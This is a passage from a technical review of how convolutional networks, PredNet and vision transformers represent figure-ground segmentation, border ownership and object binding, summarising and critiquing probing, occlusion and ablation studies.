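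If the score for "grand piano" is 20 on the intact picture and 15 with the keyboard covered, the keyboard's importance is 0.25. If covering a piece of carpet lowers the score to 19, the carpet's importance is 0.05. A negative value means the covered part was lowering the score. On an image 512 pixels wide, the square has 13 × 13 = 169 positions if it stays within the image, so one map takes 169 runs of the network.

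The researchers then averaged the importance over the object's pixels and over the background's pixels. The background mattered less in deeper networks, which fits the recognition results. However, the object's pixels also mattered less in deeper networks when the background was white or congruent. Deeper networks seem to cope better with any missing piece, perhaps because they recognise an object from several parts and can do without one. A fall in the background's importance alone therefore does not show better separation.

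The comparison also covers different images for different networks. ResNet-6 performed so poorly that many of its scores were near zero, so the researchers included only images for which the correct category was among that network's top five. The images that ResNet-6 got right were presumably easier than average. A square 128 pixels wide will also often cover parts of both the object and the background, which blurs the map around the outline. The researchers also ran the analysis with squares 64 and 256 pixels wide.

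### Training on objects without backgrounds

If a deep network learns to separate objects from their backgrounds, removing the backgrounds before training should help it less than it helps a shallow network. To test this, Seijdel and colleagues trained new ResNets with 6, 10, 18 and 34 layers on about 9,000 pictures of birds, elephants, horses and zebras. One set of networks was trained on the full pictures and the other on only the animals, cut out by a segmentation network. They trained each network from 10 random starting points, which makes this experiment more convincing than the comparison of single networks.

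All four designs learned faster at first from the cut-out animals. ResNet-6 stayed more accurate with cut-outs through all 100 passes over the data, but the advantage soon disappeared in the deeper networks. ResNet-6 and ResNet-10 also reached 95% of their best accuracy significantly earlier with cut-outs. Every ResNet-6 run with cut-outs reached that level before every run with full pictures (test statistic = 0).

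Deeper networks can evidently learn to manage without the help that shallow networks need. But the task had only 10 categories, seven of them birds, and the researchers left out ResNets with more than 34 layers because those networks overfitted. The deeper networks may also have compensated for the backgrounds by learning which backgrounds go with which animal.

### Is this segmentation?

Seijdel and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently deep network can, in effect, perform scene segmentation. They mean only that deeper networks are better at selecting the features that belong to the object's category, and that the outcome resembles figure-ground segmentation.

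A network could achieve this outcome without distinguishing figure from ground at all. Suppose that a network's score for "piano" is a sum of evidence over all positions,

score = Σᵢ e(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is the activity at position i and e measures how much it looks like part of a piano. One way to ignore a lawn behind the piano is to find the figure first and leave the other positions out of the sum. Another is to have features so specific to pianos that e is close to zero for grass. Both networks would do well with incongruent backgrounds, and both would have occlusion maps centred on the piano. Only the first would have a signal that also separates an unfamiliar object from its surroundings.

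Selecting the figure differs from selecting a familiar object's features when that object lies behind something else. If a chair stands in front of a piano, the piano is ground at the border between them, but a network that selects piano features would select it anyway. Seijdel and colleagues always pasted the target object in front, so their results can't show which kind of selection the networks perform.

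Comparing networks of different depths also can't show where in a network the selection happens. ResNet-152 could do it gradually or all at once, early or late, and still get the same recognition scores.

### Following the background from layer to layer

As a first look inside individual networks, Seijdel and colleagues made heatmaps by summing the absolute activity of all the filters in each layer. In networks trained on full pictures, activity over the background faded from layer to layer. They interpret this as a sign that the network segments the object before classifying it, but the heatmaps come from one training run and have no numerical score. Strong activity also doesn't necessarily mark the figure. For example, a layer of edge detectors will be more active over a zebra than over a clear sky, whichever is the figure.

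Loke, Seijdel and colleagues (2023), in *Human visual cortex and deep convolutional neural network care deeply about object background*, measured the influence of backgrounds at each layer of AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. (AlexNet is an early and fairly shallow convolutional network.) They showed the networks identical objects with different artificial backgrounds or none, and used a method called representational similarity analysis:

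1. For each layer, make a table of how different its activity is for every pair of images.
2. Make a second table that predicts a large difference if one image has a background and the other doesn't, and a small difference otherwise.
3. Make similar tables for how complex the background is and for the object's category.
4. Correlate the layer's table with each of the predicted ones, while holding the other two constant.

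Activity in the early layers depended mostly on whether there was a background and how complex it was. The object's category became important only in later layers, especially in the deeper networks. EEG recordings from 62 people showed the same order. The presence of a background affected the signal after 87 milliseconds, its complexity after 91 and the object's category after 110.

Loke and colleagues call the first of these effects "segmentation", but their method compares whole images. A layer can distinguish a bare object from the same object on a busy background by the amount of texture in the image, without any information about which positions belong to the object. In their control, networks with random weights also distinguished between images with and without backgrounds, which supports this explanation.

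In untrained networks, the effect of the background persisted until just before the output, but in trained networks it mostly disappeared in the later layers as the effect of category grew. Training therefore leads a network to discard differences between backgrounds. The network could do this by separating figure from ground, but it could equally do it through features that respond only to objects it was trained to recognize.

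### Decoding from convolutional layers

Researchers seem to have decoded figure and ground directly from convolutional networks much less often than from transformers. In *The Effect of Divisive Normalization in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Figure Ground Assignment*, Cimaszewski, Sánchez Giraldo and Schwartz report a small experiment with the first two convolutional layers of AlexNet. They took patches of photographs in which people had marked the figure side of each contour, ran them through the trained network, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which side was background. This tests border ownership, not whether an interior position is figure.

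Accuracy was about 64%. An older model of area V1, which has fewer layers and uses filters designed to encode images efficiently, had reached 76% on the same task. Cimaszewski and colleagues suggest that filters suited to recognising objects differ from those suited to assigning borders. They also tried divisive normalization, which divides each unit's response by the pooled responses of its neighbours, as neurons seem to do. It raised accuracy by about 5% after the first layer but made no difference after the second.

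These results are weak evidence about the network as a whole, because AlexNet has three more convolutional layers and the small patches exclude most of the context. A modest score this early also fits the transformer results, where early layers do well only on easy images.

Middle layers look somewhat more promising. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network trained for image classification* (2018) searched a classifier for units that respond to curved boundaries as V4 neurons do. Some of these units, particularly in the middle layers, seemed to prefer the boundaries of objects, judging by the photographs that drove them most strongly. The network had never received any information about boundaries. But this is a visual impression, and a unit can respond to an object's boundary without signalling which side of it the object is on.

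A fairer comparison with transformers would apply the July 2026 procedure, including the artificial images, to every stage of a ResNet and of a newer design such as ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows several features from transformers. Surroundedness would be the most informative cue, because a model can't detect it from short pieces of outline.

### How to test a unit for border ownership

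Ye, Wessel and Franken (2025), in *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos*, gave an artificial network the same border-ownership test that neuroscientists use on monkeys. They placed one edge of a 50-pixel-wide grey square at the centre of the picture. A light square to the left of the edge and a dark square to the right give identical input to a unit whose receptive field covers only this edge. Two more scenes repeat the comparison with light and dark swapped.

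Let a₁ and a₂ be a unit's responses when the square is on the left, for the two arrangements of light and dark, and let b₁ and b₂ be its responses when the square is on the right. The border-ownership index is

index = (a₁ − b₁ + a₂ − b₂) / (a₁ + b₁ + a₂ + b₂)

A unit with a₁ = 8, b₁ = 4, a₂ = 6 and b₂ = 3 has an index of 7/21 = 0.33, so it prefers figures on the left. A plain edge detector that responds only to light on the left might have a₁ = b₁ = 8 and a₂ = b₂ = 2. Its index is 0, because moving the square to the other side does not change its response.

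Ye and colleagues used 10 orientations of the square and averaged each unit's index over them, taking direction into account. They shuffled the labels for the square's side 5,000 times to see how large an average could arise by chance. They counted a unit as a border-ownership unit if p was below 0.05, so about 5% of units would pass even if none had a real preference.

Units were eligible only if their receptive field included the centre of the edge and fit within 20 pixels of that point. The nearest corners of the square were 25 pixels away. The researchers measured receptive fields with single white or black pixels on a grey background. This probably underestimates how much of the picture can affect a unit, because a single pixel may be too weak to have a visible effect where a whole edge would. They also showed each pixel for only four time steps and each square for 20, which gave the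 square's influence more time to spread through the network.

### Border ownership in a network that predicts video

The network, PredNet, has convolutional layers but isn't feedforward. It learned to predict the next frame of videos filmed from cars in Germany, without labels of any kind. PredNet has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and each contains units that hold the network's current expectation (R units) and units that hold its error (E units). At every time step it works as follows:

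1. The R units update from the top layer down. Each layer combines its own previous state, its last error and the state of the layer above.
2. The lowest layer produces a predicted frame.
3. The E units compare this prediction with the real frame.
4. The errors pass up through a convolution and become the target that the next layer tries to predict.

Each layer's error (E) units store positive and negative prediction errors separately, as max(0, A − P) and max(0, P − A), where A is the layer's target and P is its prediction. Training minimises the error at layer 0.

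Between 20% and 40% of the eligible E units in layers 1, 2 and 3 signalled border ownership, compared with 8.7% in layer 0. Among R units, the share was well above chance in layers 1 and 2 but not in layer 0. Only a few R units in layer 3 had small enough receptive fields for the test. *Border ownership signals emerge in an artificial neural network trained to predict future visual input*, a conference abstract on the same work, reports that the signals also became stronger with every layer. In the primate brain, border-ownership neurons are likewise less common in V1 than in V2 and V4.

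However, the size of the index can't be compared directly between PredNet and the brain, because Ye and colleagues added 1 to every response to avoid negative values, which inflates the index's denominator. One example unit has an index of 0.015 at one time step with this correction and 0.68 without it.

Most of the units' other properties resembled those of neurons. They kept their preferred side when the square moved or changed size, and many kept it over a wide range of orientations. Fragments of the square's outline elsewhere in the picture had more effect when an edge lay in the receptive field, and fragments on the non-preferred side lowered the response more than those on the preferred side. But in PredNet, unlike in monkeys, fragments on both sides often changed the response in the same direction. The researchers suggest this may be because PredNet lacks separate excitatory and inhibitory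 units.

The signals also outlasted the information that caused them. Ye and colleagues showed a square for four time steps and then replaced it with a single edge that divided the whole picture, so that nothing indicated which side was the figure. The units kept responding differently depending on where the square had been. Slow decay alone doesn't explain this, because the responses faded faster when a simple pattern gave way to a blank screen. When a square appeared on the opposite side instead, the signal quickly reversed. Border-ownership neurons in monkeys behave the same way.

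### Why would predicting video produce these signals?

The parts of an object usually move together, so a network that represents which side owns an edge can better predict which pixels will move with that edge. To test whether PredNet needs video to develop border-ownership units, Ye and colleagues trained a new copy on sequences that each repeated a single frame. This copy had no significant share of border-ownership units, but another copy trained on video at half the frame rate did.

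The control is informative, but repeating frames makes the task easier as well as removing motion. After seeing the first of several identical frames, a network can predict the rest by copying each pixel, without using any information about its surroundings. Still images can also provide a hard task, as they do for the masked autoencoders in the July 2026 study, which carry figure-ground information without having learned from video. So the network trained on repeated frames may lack border ownership more because its task was easy than because it saw no motion.

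Ye and colleagues also tested whether the units contribute to prediction. They set the activity of some border-ownership units to zero and compared the damage with that from silencing the same number of other eligible units. The measure was the relative increase in the squared prediction error,

relative increase = (error after − error before) / error before

In most parts of the network, silencing border-ownership units did more harm than silencing other units, both on videos of a moving square and on videos of one to five squares moving in different directions. The difference remained when the researchers matched the two groups for how strongly they responded to the videos, so higher activity in border-ownership units does not fully explain it.

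Unlike decoding, this intervention shows that the network's output depends on these units. But the researchers had picked the units by their responses to squares, so it isn't too surprising that these units mattered for videos of squares. The evidence from real street scenes is weaker. Border-ownership units in layer 2 contributed more than the others in those scenes, but the data were too variable to repeat the comparison with matched groups. The experiment also can't separate border ownership from everything else the same units encode. A more specific test would reverse a unit's preferred side and check whether the network then predicts that the wrong region will move.

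### Feedforward networks trained to segment or to assign borders

Feedforward networks have produced less brain-like signals. Ye and colleagues discuss a 2019 study in which Hu, Khan, Niebur and Tripp found border-ownership signals in a feedforward network trained on scene segmentation. Unlike those in the brain, these signals changed with the size of the figure. They also seemed to depend on differences inside the units' receptive fields, so the units may not have been using distant context.

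In any feedforward network, a unit must respond identically to two pictures that are identical across the whole area connected to it through the layers below, so it can't signal border ownership when the pictures differ only outside that area. Tests of border ownership use pictures that match within the unit's measured receptive field. A unit can pass only if the area connected to it is larger than that field, for example because distant pixels affect it only when an edge is present nearby. With 3 by 3 filters and no downsampling, it takes 25 layers for a unit at the middle of one side of a 50-pixel square to reach the nearest corners.

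Yip, Moroze and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching human visual perception through AI-based representation of figure-ground segregation*, trained feedforward networks directly on border ownership. They generated pictures of two overlapping rectangles and trained AlexNet, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 (which applies filters of several sizes side by side in each layer) to report whether the left or the right rectangle was in front. Because the networks received the correct answer for every training picture, the experiment can show how a feedforward network solves the problem when trained to do so, but not that border ownership emerges without such training.

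The networks relied heavily on one local cue. Yip and colleagues divided the outlines into eight kinds of fragment and tested all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of present and missing fragments. They described the accuracy R by

R = β₀ + Σᵢ dᵢFᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢⱼFᵢFⱼ + g(N)

where Fᵢ is 1 if fragment i is present and 0 if it's missing, N is the number of fragments present, and g is a curve for the general benefit of having more of them. Only one fragment had a large positive weight d. It lies at the corner where the rectangles overlap and helps form a T-junction, the place where the outline of the rear rectangle stops against the edge of the front one.

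The other seven weights were close to zero or slightly negative, but those fragments may still have helped. N is the sum of the F values, and N² is a combination of the F values and their products, so the curve g can account for any benefit the fragments share. Only the differences between the weights are meaningful, and these still single out the T-junction.

The task with two rectangles requires much less context than the lone square used for PredNet, because a small window around a T-junction can show which surface is in front, and a lone square has no T-junctions. A network could therefore get nearly every picture of two rectangles right and still fail to identify which side of a lone square's edge is the figure.

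The learned rules also generalized only partly to new stimuli. Networks trained on outlined rectangles performed near chance on filled ones, but networks trained on filled rectangles did much better on outlined ones. All three networks trained on outlined rectangles beat chance on outlined circles, with ResNet-50 doing best and AlexNet worst.

To see how the decision develops across layers, Yip and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the positions that support a network's answer. For each feature map Aᵏ in a layer, it averages the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the map's values, which gives a weight αₖ. The heatmap is then

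max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

enlarged to the size of the picture. In early layers, it lit up scattered edges and corners. In middle layers it followed longer pieces of contour, and in the deepest layers it shrank to a compact area around the overlap. This agrees with the importance of the T-junction, but a Grad-CAM map shows where a layer holds evidence for the answer, not whether the layer marks one rectangle as figure and the other as ground. The compactness is also partly a matter of resolution, since the last maps have few positions and enlarging them produces smooth blobs.

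### Can depth replace feedback?

Most of the physiological evidence points to feedback in the brain's figure-ground organisation, but Seijdel and colleagues suggest that additional layers can do the same work. Their argument starts from the similarity between a residual network and a recurrent one, which applies the same step repeatedly:

residual: xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

recurrent: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + f(xₜ)

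A residual network whose blocks all have the same weights performs the same computation as a recurrent network, with layers in place of time steps. A deep enough feedforward network can therefore imitate any fixed number of recurrent steps on a single image, but it does not follow that training finds such a solution.

Seijdel and colleagues tested three networks from the CORnet family, which was designed to resemble the visual system. CORnet-Z is feedforward, CORnet-R is recurrent, and CORnet-S has both recurrence and skip connections. Incongruent backgrounds impaired CORnet-S less than CORnet-Z, much as they impaired ResNet-18 less than ResNet-6. But CORnet-Z is also shallower than CORnet-S and has a different number of parameters, as the researchers point out, so the improvement may not come from recurrence.

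Yip and colleagues see signs that feedforward processing is not enough. When they replaced the outlines of their rectangles with dashes, Inception-v3's accuracy stayed above 95% as long as the gaps were no longer than the visible pieces, but all three networks failed when the gaps were four or five times as long. The networks' accuracy also kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of visible fragments, while the responses of border-ownership neurons level off after a few. The researchers think that feedback and lateral connections allow the brain to use less information.

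A lack of suitable training could explain the networks' failure on broken outlines just as well as a lack of feedback, because they had only seen unbroken ones. Doshi (2025) reports that feedforward networks trained to recognise objects don't join separate edge pieces into contours as people do, but can learn to with further training on that task. Receptive fields that grow gradually from layer to layer help, as does being most sensitive to gently curving contours. So poor performance on broken outlines is not good evidence that a network needs feedback.

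Border ownership itself can be computed without feedback once a figure-ground map exists. In the model described in *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership* (2010), each unit in the third layer receives excitation from one second-layer unit and inhibition from its neighbour. If F is the second layer's figure signal, this amounts roughly to

B = max(0, F(left) − F(right))

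which is positive only where there is figure on the left and ground on the right. The hard part is to get F in the first place. A vision transformer whose patches already carry a readable figure signal could compute B with very little extra work.

Researchers who think the brain uses feedback disagree about where it comes from. In *Figure-Ground Organization Emerges in a Deep Net with a Feedback Loop* (2015), Zipser, Yu and Olshausen sent signals back from the top of a recognition network, where they had found units that respond preferentially to people. The feedback changed the activity in lower layers so that the figure emerged from its surroundings. With Rubin's vase, either the faces or the vase developed in detail, depending on where they focused the feedback. This shows that knowledge of objects can organise an image, and it would help explain why people tend to see familiar shapes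 as figures.

Feedback from object recognition can't be how the brain first assigns borders, however. Border-ownership signals appear well before neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, which recognises objects, respond selectively to shape (Von der Heydt, 2023, *Visual cortical processing*). The feedback would have to come from a faster source. In the model by Hu and colleagues, it comes from "grouping" cells, which respond to roughly object-like arrangements of edges without identifying the object. *Early recurrence enables figure border ownership* (2019) argues that even feedback from V4 may be too slow, and proposes that the signals come from the dorsal stream, a separate set of visual areas that process motion and location. It presents its model as a convolutional network with extra constraints. Each edge has a pair of units with opposite preferred sides, and dorsal-stream units with large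 receptive fields boost the one whose preferred side contains the figure.

Zipser and colleagues also conclude that recognition may not require separating figure from ground first, because feedforward networks recognise objects well without explicitly representing surfaces. If so, training on image labels only weakly encourages a convolutional network to learn the separation, and adding layers wouldn't necessarily change that.

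Even if a feedforward network learned to separate figure from background perfectly, it would still differ from a network with feedback in two ways. First, a feedforward network that processes one frame at a time has no memory of earlier frames, so it must respond to the same ambiguous edge in the same way every time, whereas PredNet's units continued to signal which side a square had been on after it was gone. Second, feedback can deliver information about the whole figure to early units, which have small receptive fields and can locate the edge precisely. In a feedforward network such as ResNet-50, only the late units on coarse grids have enough context to recognise a large figure. Vision transformers avoid this trade-off between context and spatial precision.

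## Does a network that separates figure from ground also know which patches form one object?

Suppose two dogs stand on a lawn with their shoulders touching. A perfect figure-ground map labels every patch on either dog 1, for figure. Two patches on the same dog have the labels (1, 1), and so do two patches on different dogs, so a pair's labels alone cannot show whether both patches belong to the same dog. Counting connected regions of figure works if the dogs stand apart, but it merges touching dogs into one object and counts one dog as two if a fence post in front splits it.

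Telling the dogs apart requires object binding. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Yihao Li, Saeed Salehi, Lyle Ungar and Konrad Kording looked for it in frozen vision transformers. They call the property IsSameObject, which is 1 if two patches belong to the same object and 0 otherwise.

### Four ways to compare two patches

Let x and y be the vectors of two patches at the same layer. Li, Salehi and colleagues trained several probes to predict IsSameObject from x and y:

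- Linear: σ(w · x + w · y + b)
- Diagonal quadratic: σ(Σₘ wₘxₘyₘ + b)
- Full quadratic: σ(xᵀWy + b), where W is a symmetric matrix
- Pointwise: Σ꜀ p(c)q(c), where p = softmax(Vx + a) and q = softmax(Vy + a)

The linear probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores, so it can't determine whether two patches belong to the same object. If patches on the first dog score +1 and patches on the second score −1, two patches from the same dog sum to +2 or −2, while one patch from each dog sums to 0. No single threshold on the sum separates same-dog pairs from different-dog pairs.

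| Pair | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the first dog | 2 | 1 |
| Both on the second dog | −2 | 1 |
| One on each dog | 0 | −1 |

No threshold on the sum can separate 2 and −2 from 0. Other scores don't help, because the sum for a mixed pair always lies halfway between the sums for the two matching pairs. Any threshold between −1 and 1 works for the product.

The quadratic probes are built from such products. The diagonal one multiplies the two vectors number by number, so it works well only if particular numbers in the vector carry the binding signal. The full one can first combine the numbers in any way. Its score equals

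Σₘ sₘ(wₘ · x)(wₘ · y) + b, with each sₘ either +1 or −1

so it compares the patches along several directions wₘ and adds up the results. Attention also multiplies a weighted sum of one patch's numbers by a weighted sum of another's, so a later layer could compute something similar.

The pointwise probe assigns each patch to a category, then compares the categories. If it gives each of two patches a 90% chance of "dog" and a 10% chance of "cat", the score is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, even if the patches lie on different dogs. A second version uses object identities instead of categories. It has to sort patches into a fixed set of slots, although a dog has no property that would make it "object 3" in every picture.

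### Which networks carry the signal?

Li, Salehi and colleagues trained the probes on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with mask labels for many objects. Each image gives 37 × 37 = 1,369 patches, and they sampled 64 at a time. Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so a probe that always outputs "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

In DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe beat all the other probes from the middle layers on. It did better than the diagonal probe, so the signal is probably spread over many of the vector's numbers. It also did better than the category probe, so it must use more than the object's category. The table shows the quadratic probe's best layer in each network, with depth running from 0 (first layer) to 1 (last layer). The fourth column is the gain divided by the 27.4 points that the baseline gets wrong.

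| Network | Accuracy | Gain over 72.6% | Share of baseline errors removed | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 | 51% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 14.9 | 54% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 | 59% | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 11.6 | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 10.3 | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 3.7 | 14% | 0.13 |

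The depths for CLIP and the supervised network mean little because their accuracy hardly changes from layer to layer. In DINOv2-Large, the signal clearly builds through the middle layers and peaks late.

A simple baseline that applies one threshold to the distance between two patches scores 77.16%, which is better than "always different" and slightly better than the MAE probe. The paper describes this as the distance between the patches' vectors, but it also says the baseline captures dataset statistics, which sounds more like distance in the image.

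The quadratic probe is also much larger than a figure-ground probe. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, a symmetric matrix has 524,800 free entries, so the probe can learn more from its training masks. Li, Salehi and colleagues treat MAE's low score as evidence that binding comes from particular kinds of training rather than the architecture. Testing an untrained copy of each network would be a more direct control.

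### Two identical cars

It is hardest to tell which patches belong to which object when two objects are identical, because their appearance doesn't distinguish them. Li, Salehi and colleagues made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. In early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe linked patches with similar surfaces, such as those on a red car and the red boat. In middle layers it mostly linked patches of the same object. In later layers it increasingly grouped all the red cars as one object.

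A transformer can separate identical cars only by using position. Two patches with the same pixels and the same position code have the same query, key and value, so they receive the same attention output and, by induction, stay identical at every layer. The researchers also trained linear probes to predict each patch's coordinates, and the error rose markedly at layer 21. They suggest that the network uses position to bind patches and later discards it. One picture is weak evidence for this, though the explanation fits the loss of the distinction between the cars.

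To see how the network represents the separate cars, they used four identical cars, A to D, each aligned with the patch grid in the same way. They subtracted the vector of each patch on car A from the vector of the corresponding patch on B, C or D. The idea is that a patch's vector h is a sum

h = f + b

where f describes the patch's features and b the object it belongs to. Identical patches should have nearly the same f, which leaves the difference in b. The differences formed three separate clusters along the first three principal components, and the researchers conclude that IsSameObject lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

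The clusters are weaker evidence than they seem. Three cluster centres always lie in a plane, so three clusters would fit in a few dimensions however many the network uses for ordinary scenes. Each car is also shifted from car A by a fixed amount, so a code for position alone could produce similar clusters. The method counts these position differences as part of b.

### Disturbing the signal

Li, Salehi and colleagues then changed the binding signal at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They used the probe's matrix W to extract a binding component b from each patch's vector and altered it in two ways. In the first, they shuffled b among some or all of the patches in a picture, so a patch on a dog might get the component of a patch on the sofa. In the second, they used the true masks to move each patch's component toward the average for its object:

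new b = (1 − α) × (average b of the object) + α × (old b)

Setting α to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 gives every patch of an object the same component. Linear segmentation heads were retrained after each change. Instance segmentation, unlike semantic segmentation, requires a separate mask for each object.

| Change at layer 18 | Semantic mIoU | Instance mIoU | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
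| None | 44.14% | 35.14% | 0.6182 |
| Shuffle half | 41.03% | 31.39% | 0.6591 |
| Shuffle all | 39.20% | 28.19% | 0.6749 |
| Move halfway to object average (α = 0.5) | 44.91% | 36.37% | not measured |
| Replace with object average (α = 0) | 43.59% | 37.02% | not measured |

Shuffling everything lowered the instance segmentation score by 20% and the semantic segmentation score by 11%, as expected if the component helps to separate individual objects. Full replacement with the average improved only instance segmentation, perhaps because it also erased useful differences between the parts of an object. That improvement isn't surprising, since the masks supplied the answer.

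The rise in the DINO loss is more interesting, because this loss is part of the network's training objective. But shuffling any large part of the vectors might raise it. The experiment needs a control that shuffles an unrelated component of the same size, to test whether the binding component matters more. The researchers say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

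They also compared the probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next, and found correlations of 0.163 and 0.201 in two middle-layer examples. Attention therefore goes somewhat more to patches of the same object, but most of its variation has other causes.

Tartaglini and Lepori looked for the source of the binding signal by replacing the outputs of the five attention heads most sensitive to continuous outlines with their average values, then testing binding probes on later layers. In every network, they found a layer where this worsened the probe's performance more on intact shapes than on scrambled ones. In most of these layers, the difference was also larger than when they replaced the outputs of randomly chosen heads. They reasonably call the result preliminary because they picked the most favourable layer for each network.

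### The signal fades with distance

An accuracy of 90% could hide large failures, because two random patches of the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's output depends on the distance d between two patches of one object. The average probability of "same" roughly follows

P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

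The first term is a local signal that falls to 37% of its initial strength at distance λ and to 5% at 3λ. The second term, c, is a floor that doesn't depend on distance. For DINOv3-Large on COCO photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart, with λ ≈ 5.5 patches and c ≈ 0.43. For CLIP, λ was about 7.6 and c about 0.42.

The probe does worst on large objects, since they contain the most distant pairs. On ADE20K, it recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects of 2 to 4 patches, but only 61.6% in objects of 64 patches or more. Size itself seems to matter little. For pairs 6 to 10 patches apart, the probability was between 0.60 and 0.62 in all four size groups.

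Singal found the decay with three kinds of probe and concludes that it belongs to the network's representation. But all three probes were trained on pairs with the same statistics. Distant patches are less likely to belong to one object, so training on such pairs can teach a probe to lower its output with distance when the other evidence is uncertain. Training on pairs matched for distance would remove that correlation. The size of the decay also varied between probes, from 0.19 to 0.44 in DINOv3.

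The floor, which Singal reads as binding that survives at any distance, is also hard to interpret. A probability of 0.43 for two patches of the same object is meaningful only in comparison with the probability for two patches of different objects equally far apart. If that were also 0.43, the probe couldn't distinguish the two kinds of pair.

The result is clearer for objects of the same class, such as the two dogs. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at rejecting pairs from two objects of the same class than pairs from objects of different classes. This gap stayed about the same when Singal matched the pairs for distance or object size. A classifier that used only the similarity of the two vectors had a gap of about 5 to 6 points, so similar appearance seems to explain only part of the gap. On COCO, the gap was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 points for objects smaller than 24 patches.

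Singal's measurements partly conflict with the picture of the red cars, in which DINOv2 merged objects of one class toward the output. Across many photographs, DINOv2's same-class gap was largest about halfway through the network (13.5 points) and smallest at the last layer (4.0 points). The measurements cover only four layers but include far more objects than the single picture.

The probe also linked a part, such as a mug's handle, with the whole mug as often as it linked two patches within the whole. Partly hidden objects bound as well as fully visible ones when the two groups were matched for size. Without that matching, they seemed to bind 8 to 10 points better.

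The paper has a single author and mainly studies two networks. Its comparison with CLIP and MAE uses one layer and one probe per network. Singal measures distance in a straight line, which is a poor measure for objects such as a curled-up snake, and doesn't identify what causes the decay. But the main pattern appears in two datasets, so it probably isn't an artifact of one dataset.

### Do networks group patches as people do?

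People also find some pairs harder than others. Adeli and colleagues placed two dots on each of 255 COCO photographs and asked 72 students whether the dots were on the same object. Each photograph was used with four pairs of dots, near or far apart and on the same or different objects, and one dot was always at the centre. The students answered correctly 90% of the time. When both dots were on one object, they answered fastest if the dots were close together and more slowly if they were farther apart. Distance made little difference when the dots were on different objects.

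The researchers trained a small neural network on about 30,000 other pairs to answer the same question from the two patches' vectors in a vision network's last layer. Half of the test pairs were on the same object, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In a separate test, they trained a readout to predict people's average reaction time for each pair.

| Network | Training | Same or different | Agreement with reaction times |
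|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-B | Self-distillation | 91.9% | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | Self-distillation | 89.0% | 0.77 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt-B | Copied from a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7% | 0.76 |
| MAE ViT-B | Masked patches | 80.7% | 0.74 |
| DINO ViT-B | Self-distillation | 76.5% | 0.71 |
| ViT-B (ImageNet-21K) | Image labels | 72.2% | 0.59 |
| ViT-B (ImageNet-1K) | Image labels | 70.6% | 0.59 |
| ConvNeXt-B (ImageNet-21K) | Image labels | 67.4% | 0.56 |
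| ConvNeXt-B (ImageNet-1K) | Image labels | 60.0% | 0.47 |

The ConvNeXt scores depend heavily on how the network was trained. A convolutional network can evidently encode strong binding information when trained with a transformer as its teacher, but the versions trained on image labels encoded much less in their last layer.

An agreement score of 1 means that the network predicts the reaction times of half the participants as well as the other half's times do. The times of the two halves correlate at only 0.42, because reaction times are noisy. If the noise in the two halves is independent, a perfect prediction of the underlying average would correlate with either half at √0.42 = 0.65, for a score of about 1.5. DINOv3's score of 0.83 is therefore roughly half of the maximum. DINOv3's predictions also correlated with reaction times within each of the four kinds of pair (0.32 to 0.43), so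 differences between the kinds don't fully explain the agreement.

Adeli and colleagues then tested whether patch similarities cause the agreement. They retrained the last block of each label-trained network to classify images while matching DINOv3's Gram matrix, which records the similarities between its patches. For the two transformers, agreement with people rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70. Matching DINOv3's class token instead did not improve agreement. The extra training on image labels doesn't explain the gain either, because networks retrained without the Gram matrix classified images just as accurately. This is good evidence that patch similarities matter for predicting human grouping, although the improved networks were also copying a network that already predicted it well.

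### Why does MAE pass one test and nearly fail the other?

The large masked autoencoder, MAE-L, is among the best networks for separating figure from ground and the worst in the IsSameObject comparison. DINOv2-L has the reverse profile, with the top binding score but only the 21st of 25 figure-ground scores (96.8%) in *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*. The studies differ in almost everything else:

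| Study | Network | Question | Images | Probe and layer | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 study | MAE-L | Figure or ground? | One main object | Linear, best layer | 98.1% | 79.8% |
| Li, Salehi and colleagues | MAE-L | Same object? | Scenes with many objects | Quadratic, best layer | 76.3% | 72.6% |
| Singal | MAE-L | Same object? | COCO photographs | One probe, one layer | AUROC 0.54 | 0.5 |
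| Adeli and colleagues | MAE-B | Same object? | COCO photographs | Small network, last layer | 80.7% | 50% |
| Tartaglini and Lepori | MAE-B | Same object? | Two identical blobs | Quadratic, best layer | 99.0% | 50.1% |

Part of the contradiction disappears because a good figure-ground signal is enough to tell whether two patches belong together when there is only one object. They do if both are figure or both are ground, and only scenes with several objects require more information. If each label is right 98.1% of the time and errors are independent, comparing two labels is correct with probability 0.981² + 0.019² = 96%. MAE-L should therefore do very well on pairs from the photographs in the July 2026 study.

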